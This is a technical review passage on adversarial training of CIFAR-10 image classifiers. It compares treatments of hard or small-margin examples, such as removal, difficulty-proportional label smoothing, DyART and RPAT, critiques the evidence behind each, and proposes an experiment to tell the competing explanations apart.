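Next, to show that learning the hard examples reduces robustness, Lee and colleagues add a feature that represents memorisation to the task by Tsipras and colleagues. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 where it is present, and its mean is the label, y = +1 or −1, times the strength in the table. The adversary's budget lies between the weak and the strong value.

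| Feature | Normal examples | Hard examples in training | Hard examples in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | strong | absent | absent |
| Many non-robust features | weak | weak | weak |
| Memorisation feature | absent | strong | weak |

As in the original task, adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight. With m normal and n hard examples, it gives the robust feature and the memorisation feature weights in the ratio m to n. More hard examples therefore shift weight to a feature that the adversary can reverse on new data. From this, the team derives two theorems about adding hard examples:

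- On normal test examples, both standard and robust accuracy fall.
- On hard test examples, standard accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls.

The theorem about normal examples depends on the assumption that the constant b in the classifier's score is not zero. Normal examples have no memorisation feature, so their score is the robust feature times its weight, plus b. If b is zero, shrinking the weight shrinks the score but never changes its sign, and accuracy stays the same however many hard examples there are. However, zero is the best choice for b when the two classes are equally common and symmetric.

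The effect is tiny even with a fairly large constant. Suppose the strong value is 2, the budget is 1 and b is 0.5. If hard examples make up a tenth of the training set, robust accuracy on normal examples falls from 81.23% to 81.20%.

The theorem about hard examples depends mostly on the assumption about the memorisation feature. In the model, this feature is strong in training and weak in testing, so the failure on new data follows directly from the assumption. All hard examples also share this one feature, whereas a network that memorises an image would normally use details specific to that image. The model is a clear statement of the hypothesis, but the evidence has to come from the experiments.

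### Tests on CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images, a fifth of the training set, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the rest. They measured robust accuracy with A3 (adaptive auto attack), which gives results much like AutoAttack's.

| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
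| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points. Hard images therefore seem to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs and reduce it under attack, much as non-robust features do.

Training on 10,000 images alone gave a much larger contrast. With ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest, giving 77.60% standard accuracy compared with 78.46%. With adversarial training, the results depended strongly on the budget:

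| Training budget | Easiest 10,000: standard | Easiest: robust | Hardest 10,000: standard | Hardest: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

At 8/255, the network trained on hard images has a robust accuracy below chance, which can happen when a classifier relies on fragile patterns. This is good evidence that a network learns little of general use from adversarial training on hard images alone. The result agrees with an earlier one by Liu and colleagues, who used a different network and equal numbers of images from each class.

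In a test of memorisation, a network trained with the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network trained without them classified none correctly. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hard images must have a memorisation feature. But they had chosen images that a network kept misclassifying even while training on them, so a network that had never seen them was bound to do badly. Mislabelled or ambiguous images would give the same result.

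In a better test, the team gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels and compared the network at the end of training with one trained on the correct labels and one trained without those images.

| The 5,000 hardest images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered standard accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the correct labels of these images were hardly better than random ones for robustness. Removing the images raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points, but the two networks trained on them had probably overfitted by then. In a shorter run that removed the same number of images from epoch 90 onward, the gain was only 0.8 points, so early stopping probably provides much of the same benefit.

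### How far removal can go

Robust accuracy improved as Lee and colleagues removed up to 20% of the training images, but began to fall when they removed more. They acknowledge that real images do not divide neatly into normal and hard ones. The best share to remove also depends on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy from 71.96% to 72.64% at 4/255, but lowered it from 83.04% to 82.70% at 2/255.

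Class proportions may explain more of the gain than memorisation does. The hardest images are concentrated in a few classes, so removing them changes the class proportions in the training data. The team checked this with TRADES, removing 10% of the images either from the whole set or equally from each class. They ranked difficulty by errors during training, by loss, by the distance between prediction and label, and by how well networks classify an image they have not trained on.

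| Measure of difficulty | Robust accuracy, hardest 10% overall | Robust accuracy, hardest 10% of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Errors during training | 54.64% | 54.22% |
| Loss | 54.45% | 54.01% |
| Distance between prediction and label | 54.28% | 54.07% |
| Accuracy when left out of training | 54.25% | 53.97% |

TRADES without any removal reached 54.08% robust accuracy, and removing equal numbers from each class changed this by less than 0.15 points in either direction. If memorising hard images were the main problem, removing the hardest cats and the hardest trucks in equal numbers should also have helped. Thinning out the confusing classes may instead help by moving the boundary towards them, which makes their neighbours more robust. The best boundary moves the same way in the Gaussian example with unequal classes. Per-class robust accuracy after removal would test this, but the paper gives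 per-class figures only for label smoothing.

### Softer labels for harder images

Softening the labels keeps the hard images in training. Lee and colleagues call their method difficulty proportional label smoothing, or DPLS. It counts how often the network misclassifies each unaltered image during the first 90 epochs, and rescales the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty of 0 and the hardest a difficulty of 1. For the remaining epochs, the label gives the correct class a probability of

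1 − (1 − λ) · difficulty,

and shares the rest equally among the other classes. On CIFAR-10 λ is 0.5. An image with difficulty 0.1 keeps 95% of its probability on the correct class, and the hardest image keeps 50%, with about 5.6% on each of the other nine.

The team compared DPLS with removing the hardest 10% of images, with uniform smoothing of about the same average strength, and with giving hard images less weight in the loss. Robust accuracy is again measured under A3.

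| Change to training | Ordinary adversarial training: standard | Robust | TRADES: standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Removal | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| Less weight on hard images | 86.1% | 53.2% | 84.63% | 54.88% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

DPLS gains the most robustness and loses almost no standard accuracy. Since uniform smoothing hardly helps, the benefit must come from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. With ordinary adversarial training, the hard classes improved more than the easy ones. Robust accuracy rose from 35.98% to 39.44% on birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs, and from 67.62% to 68.66% on the other five classes.

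The lower weights work here because they come from a long record of errors. Liu and colleagues had instead weighted each image by the network's current confidence in the correct class under attack. In a fast form of adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. But when Lee and colleagues used the same weights in ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy fell to 21.93%, probably because an image the network has not yet learned gets little weight, so the network may never learn it.

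The theoretical argument for DPLS is weaker than its results. The proof is meant to show that the best label probability is proportional to the strength of an example's robust feature. But the quantity it minimises is linear in each label probability, so the minimum is always at one of the limits, 0.5 or 1. With two classes, a label probability of 0.5 gives the network no information about the class. Under this model, it is therefore best to remove some examples and leave the others unchanged, rather than soften them by degrees.

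Unequal treatment of examples produced false robustness in GAIRAT, so the choice of attack matters here too. On CIFAR-10, DPLS still improved accuracy under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and so cannot be misled by gradients. Accuracy rose from 61.13% to 62.14% with ordinary adversarial training and from 60.84% to 62.11% with TRADES.

The results on SVHN are less reliable. With ordinary adversarial training, DPLS raised accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A3. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like gradient masking. Their baseline was also weak, since Dong and colleagues reached 46.61% under AutoAttack with a smaller network and no smoothing.

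DPLS adds less to stronger methods. It raised MART's robust accuracy from 52.19% to 53.18%, and added about half a point to adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's parameters during training, and to robust self-training with a million generated images. Extra images and softer labels may partly solve the same problem, because an image is easier to learn without memorisation when the training set contains similar ones.

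## Whether pushing the boundary away from vulnerable examples helps

GAIRAT gives examples near the decision boundary more weight, MMA and RAAT perturb them less, and Lee and colleagues remove the hardest examples or soften their labels. These treatments suit different kinds of examples. Extra weight should help if the network could learn an image robustly but hasn't trained on it enough. Smaller perturbations or softer labels are better if the image is ambiguous, because a wide margin would be a mistake. Removal is better if the image lacks robust features, because more training only makes the network memorise it.

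The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because the methods target different images. GAIRAT gives the most weight to images the network misclassifies, whereas MMA leaves those images unperturbed and shrinks the perturbation on correctly classified images with small margins. Lee and colleagues select images that the network often misclassified during training. A method could remove those images and still give extra weight to correctly classified images near the boundary.

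Too little training is a poor explanation for images that are often misclassified. Like Liu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found that networks learn the hardest images late in adversarial training, just as robust test accuracy falls. Larger perturbation budgets made both changes steeper. With ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly. Tracking correctly classified images with small margins in the same way would show whether they behave like the hardest images.

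GAIRAT's argument also requires that the network lack the capacity to fit every image. But Dong and colleagues trained a network with TRADES that fitted almost all its attacked training images, even with random labels. Capacity may still limit how many images a network can fit in a way that generalizes to new ones.

### The speed of the boundary

Giving weight to one example could also harm others, if moving the boundary away from it brings the boundary closer to them. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this through the boundary's speed relative to an image, which is the rate at which the image's margin changes during training. If x̂ is the boundary point nearest to the image, then

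speed = (rate at which training raises the logit margin at x̂) / (dual norm of the logit margin's gradient at x̂).

The gradient in the divisor is with respect to the input. The boundary moves away from the image if training raises the logit margin at x̂, as in MMA's formula for the gradient of the margin.

In the earlier linear example, input B = (0.52, 0.52) is in the positive class and has a margin of 0.02. Suppose a negative input D lies at (0.48, 0.48), also with a margin of 0.02. If training raises the constant b at a rate of 0.07, the boundary moves away from B and towards D at a speed of 0.07/7 = 0.01.

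No classifier could widen both margins. A straight line from B to D must cross the boundary, so the two margins can total at most 0.04, the distance between the inputs. The CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart that this limit doesn't cause a conflict at the usual perturbation size, so any conflict there must come from the network or the training method.

Xu and colleagues looked for such conflicts in two partly trained ResNet-18s. One had been trained normally and had no robust accuracy, and the other had been trained adversarially and had 42% robust accuracy under PGD. They ran one step of adversarial training on a batch of images, then computed the boundary's speed for the images the network classified correctly. The boundary moved closer to some of the images with margins below 8/255 (28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second), even though the step had trained on these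 same images.

They searched for the nearest boundary points with 100 steps of FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack. FAB found a good solution for about 85% of the correctly classified images, and they left out the rest.

These percentages may overstate the conflict between images. The update is a sum of contributions from all the images in the batch, so each image's speed has one part from the image itself and another from the rest of the batch. The image's own part can also be negative, because adversarial training lowers the loss at the attacked image, which may be far from x̂. Xu and colleagues report only the total speed. Splitting it would show how often the other images make it negative.

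In a longer run, conflicts became rarer but persisted throughout training. This is mild evidence against a capacity limit, since conflicts should have become more common as the network used up its capacity. Robust overfitting also appeared in this run, so fewer conflicts on the training images do not guarantee better robustness on new ones.

### Giving priority to small margins

Xu and colleagues' training method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), adds a cost for small margins to the ordinary loss on unaltered images. For a correctly classified image with margin R, the cost is

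λ · exp(−αR) / α if R is below a threshold r₀, and zero otherwise.

Misclassified images get only the ordinary loss, so the first ten epochs of training omit the margin term. The main CIFAR-10 experiment used λ = 1000, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255.

Finding exact margins during training would take too long, because FAB has to approximate the boundary with every other class separately. DyART replaces the highest wrong score with a smooth combination of all the wrong scores,

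(1/β) · log(sum over wrong classes of exp(β · score)), with β = 5.

This value is never lower than the highest wrong score, so the resulting soft boundary is never farther from the image than the real one. Finding the nearest point on the soft boundary takes one gradient computation per search step, whatever the number of classes. A training iteration with 20 search steps still took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for ordinary adversarial training.

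In the network with ordinary training, one step of adversarial training moved the decision boundary closer to 29.2% of the vulnerable images, those with margins below 4/255, while one step of DyART moved it closer to 15.3%.

The constant α is supposed to give small margins priority, since the cost pushes on each margin in proportion to exp(−αR). With α = 3, however, an image at the threshold still gets 83% of the push that an image on the boundary gets. With α = 0, every margin below the threshold gets the same push. Xu and colleagues tested several values on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, using AutoAttack at several budgets. These results all use the same λ and r₀:

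| α | Push at the threshold, relative to the boundary | Standard accuracy | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85.10% | 78.68% | 54.78% | 21.55% |
| 3 | 83% | 85.55% | 79.21% | 54.69% | 20.79% |
| 8 | 61% | 86.36% | 79.84% | 53.93% | 20.08% |

Prioritizing examples with small margins raised standard accuracy and robustness to small perturbations, but it reduced robustness to large ones and did not improve robust accuracy at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising α from 0 to 5 increased standard accuracy from 46.19% to 49.71% and left robust accuracy at about 18.0%. Lowering the threshold from 32/255 to 24/255 without prioritizing small margins produced part of the same gain, with standard accuracy of 48.27% and robust accuracy of 18.00%.

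DyART's advantage over ordinary adversarial training must therefore come mostly from something else. One possible source is that DyART trains at the nearest boundary point, so an image with a small margin gets a small perturbation, as in MMA. DyART thus combines two pieces of advice that seemed to conflict.

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out which parts of DyART help. They started with a simpler method from Elsayed and colleagues (2018), which estimates the margin from the scores and gradients at the unaltered image. They then added parts of DyART to it and trained a VGG-16, an older and smaller network, on CIFAR-10. APGD-CE is the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack.

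| Training | Standard accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple margin estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With exponential cost as well, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| The same, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that penalising small margins more heavily is very beneficial. The exponential cost didn't help until they also raised λ from 25 to 1000, and almost all the apparent robustness then disappeared under AutoAttack.

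Replacing the simple estimate with FAB's more accurate one did not help either. By elimination, Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART works because it calculates more accurately how changes to the network affect the margin. This is plausible, since DyART adjusts the scores at the boundary point. But they did not test the effect of this calculation alone, and DyART also differs from the nearest alternatives in several other ways.

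### Whether vulnerable examples are already learned too well

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, reject the idea that attacks succeed because the network has learned the attacked images too little. They claim that it has already learned these images better than the ones it defends. Their measure of learning is perception consistency, the mean squared difference between the network's scores for the original and the attacked image:

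average over classes k of (score of k at x′ − score of k at x)².

A smaller change in the network's scores means greater consistency. Wang and Liu divided the images into failures, which the network misclassified after the perturbation, and successes, which it classified correctly. In a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, random perturbations changed the scores more for failures than for successes. Training with random perturbations narrowed the difference. In an adversarially trained network attacked with twenty-step PGD, the scores changed less for failures than for successes. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with two other networks.

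The measurement may well be right, but it does not show that the network has learned the failures better. Suppose an attack lowers the correct score and raises the closest rival's by the same amount, leaving the other eight scores unchanged:

| Image | Logit margin before | Change in each of the two scores | Logit margin after | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
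| Failure | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The failure's scores changed less, but it failed because it started so close to a tie. If two correctly classified images start with the same logit margin and the attack changes the prediction for only one, that image's margin must have fallen more. Smaller changes among failures must therefore come from lower starting margins, from scores that don't affect the prediction, or from images that were misclassified to begin with. In the paper's standard ResNet-18, about a third of the failures under PGD are images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

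Consistency by itself is also a poor measure of learning, because a network that gives every image the same scores is perfectly consistent but only 10% accurate. The comparison between training methods is further flawed because Wang and Liu changed the attack along with the training. Testing the adversarially trained network with random perturbations would show whether the reversal comes from the training or from PGD.

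From this finding, they argue that adversarial training forces the network to ignore perturbations too completely, which leaves the boundary poorly placed and more complicated. *Robust Alignment*, which shares both authors, also assumes that adversarial training complicates the boundary. Paiton and colleagues found less curvature after adversarial training, although a boundary could curve less and still have a complicated overall layout.

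Wang and Liu's remedy, RPAT, adds a penalty to adversarial training. If m is the midpoint between the original and the attacked image, the penalty is the mean squared difference between

2 · (scores at m − scores at x) and 2 · (scores at x′ − scores at m).

It encourages the scores to change at a steady rate along the way. But it is zero if the scores do not change at all, so it does not directly correct excessive consistency. It also applies to every image, not just the failures.

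Adding RPAT to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the ResNet-18's standard accuracy by 0.28 percentage points and its AutoAttack accuracy by 1.26. Adding it to TRADES raised standard accuracy by 0.35 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.15. The RPAT penalty is therefore useful with some methods, but its gains do not show that the model had learned the failure cases too well.

### The treatments under AutoAttack

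The best available comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who used many of these methods to train WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. They used two versions of the network, one with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal activity using the whole batch of images, and one with group normalisation, which does so for each image separately. A dash means they give no result for the method.

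| Treatment of examples near the boundary | Method | Batch: standard | Batch: AutoAttack | Group: standard | Group: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | Ordinary adversarial training | 85.65% | 53.20% | 85.36% | 46.27% |
| No special treatment | TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 84.67% | 49.29% |
| More weight | GAIRAT | 86.59% | 38.16% | 83.72% | 37.77% |
| More weight | MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 50.14% | 84.48% | 48.64% |
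| Smaller perturbations | MMA | 83.22% | 44.02% | 85.52% | 38.61% |
| Smaller perturbations | Friendly training with TRADES | – | – | 86.58% | 48.07% |
| Smaller perturbations | RAAT | – | – | – | – |
| Slightly more weight, smaller perturbations | DyART | 85.55% | 54.69% | 85.64% | 50.03% |
| Limit on the margin | HAT | – | – | – | – |
| Removal | Removing hard examples | – | – | – | – |
| Softer labels | DPLS | – | – | – | – |

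GAIRAT and MMA were less robust than ordinary adversarial training at all five budgets that Xu and colleagues tried, from 2/255 to 16/255. MMA therefore doesn't make up for its lower robustness at 8/255 by resisting weaker attacks better. MAIL was also less robust than TRADES, whereas its original paper reported a small gain under different settings.

With batch normalisation, DyART's robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, at almost the same standard accuracy, but only 0.4 points higher than that of TRADES. Across the twelve combinations of α, λ and r₀ that the team tried on this network, DyART's robust accuracy ranged from 53.50% to 54.82%, so TRADES's result falls within that range. DyART had a clearer advantage over TRADES in standard accuracy, which was 2.6 points higher.

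Results from other papers cannot fill the gaps. Wang and colleagues tested RAAT with AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10, but their ordinary adversarial training was 2.2 points less robust than Xu and colleagues' version, so adding RAAT's figure to the table would make its gain look like a loss. Lee and colleagues used the same architecture but a different attack, A3, so their gains from removal and DPLS are not directly comparable with DyART's.

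Wang and Liu list results for several methods on a WideResNet-34-10, many of them taken from earlier papers. GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA reach between 41% and 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Temporal ensembling, which softens the training signal using past predictions, reaches 52.88%. Ordinary adversarial training with averaged network parameters reaches 52.65%, so even here softening gives hardly any advantage over a strong baseline.

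### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these comparisons shows what a treatment does to the other images. An experiment could test this by applying each treatment to the same fixed set of images:

1. Adversarially train several networks from different random starts, and stop before robust overfitting begins.
2. Choose 2,000 training images that every network classifies correctly with a margin below 4/255. Ask people to label the attacked versions, to identify the ambiguous ones.
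3. Continue training copies of each network with one change to those images: double weight, half the perturbation, softer labels or removal. Leave one copy unchanged.
4. Repeat each treatment on 2,000 random images with the same class proportions.
5. Track the margins of the chosen images, the other training images and the test images, and measure standard accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at the full budget.

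The random sets are needed because a treatment can have an effect just by changing the amount of training data or the balance between classes. Doubling the weight should give the most informative results, since the explanations predict different effects on other images:

| Cause of the small margins | Similar test images, same class | Similar test images, other classes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
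| Too little training | Wider margins | Little change | Little change |
| Ambiguity | Wider margins | Narrower margins | Little change |
| Missing robust features | Little change | Little change | Narrower margins if memorisation does harm |
| Limited capacity | Wider margins | Narrower margins | Narrower margins, but less so in a larger network |

The margins of the chosen images would probably widen whichever explanation is correct, so measuring them would not distinguish the explanations. The results might also differ among these images. If extra weight helps the clear images and softer labels help the ambiguous ones, no single treatment is right for all images with small margins.

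A more direct test would split the boundary's speed into contributions from individual images, to show which images push the boundary towards a given neighbour and whether those images received extra weight.

Measuring the margins would take the most computation. With ten classes, 100 steps of FAB take about 1,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 11 for an epoch of ten-step adversarial training. Measuring all 50,000 training images once would therefore take about as much computation as 90 epochs of training, whereas a random sample of 5,000 would take about as much as nine.
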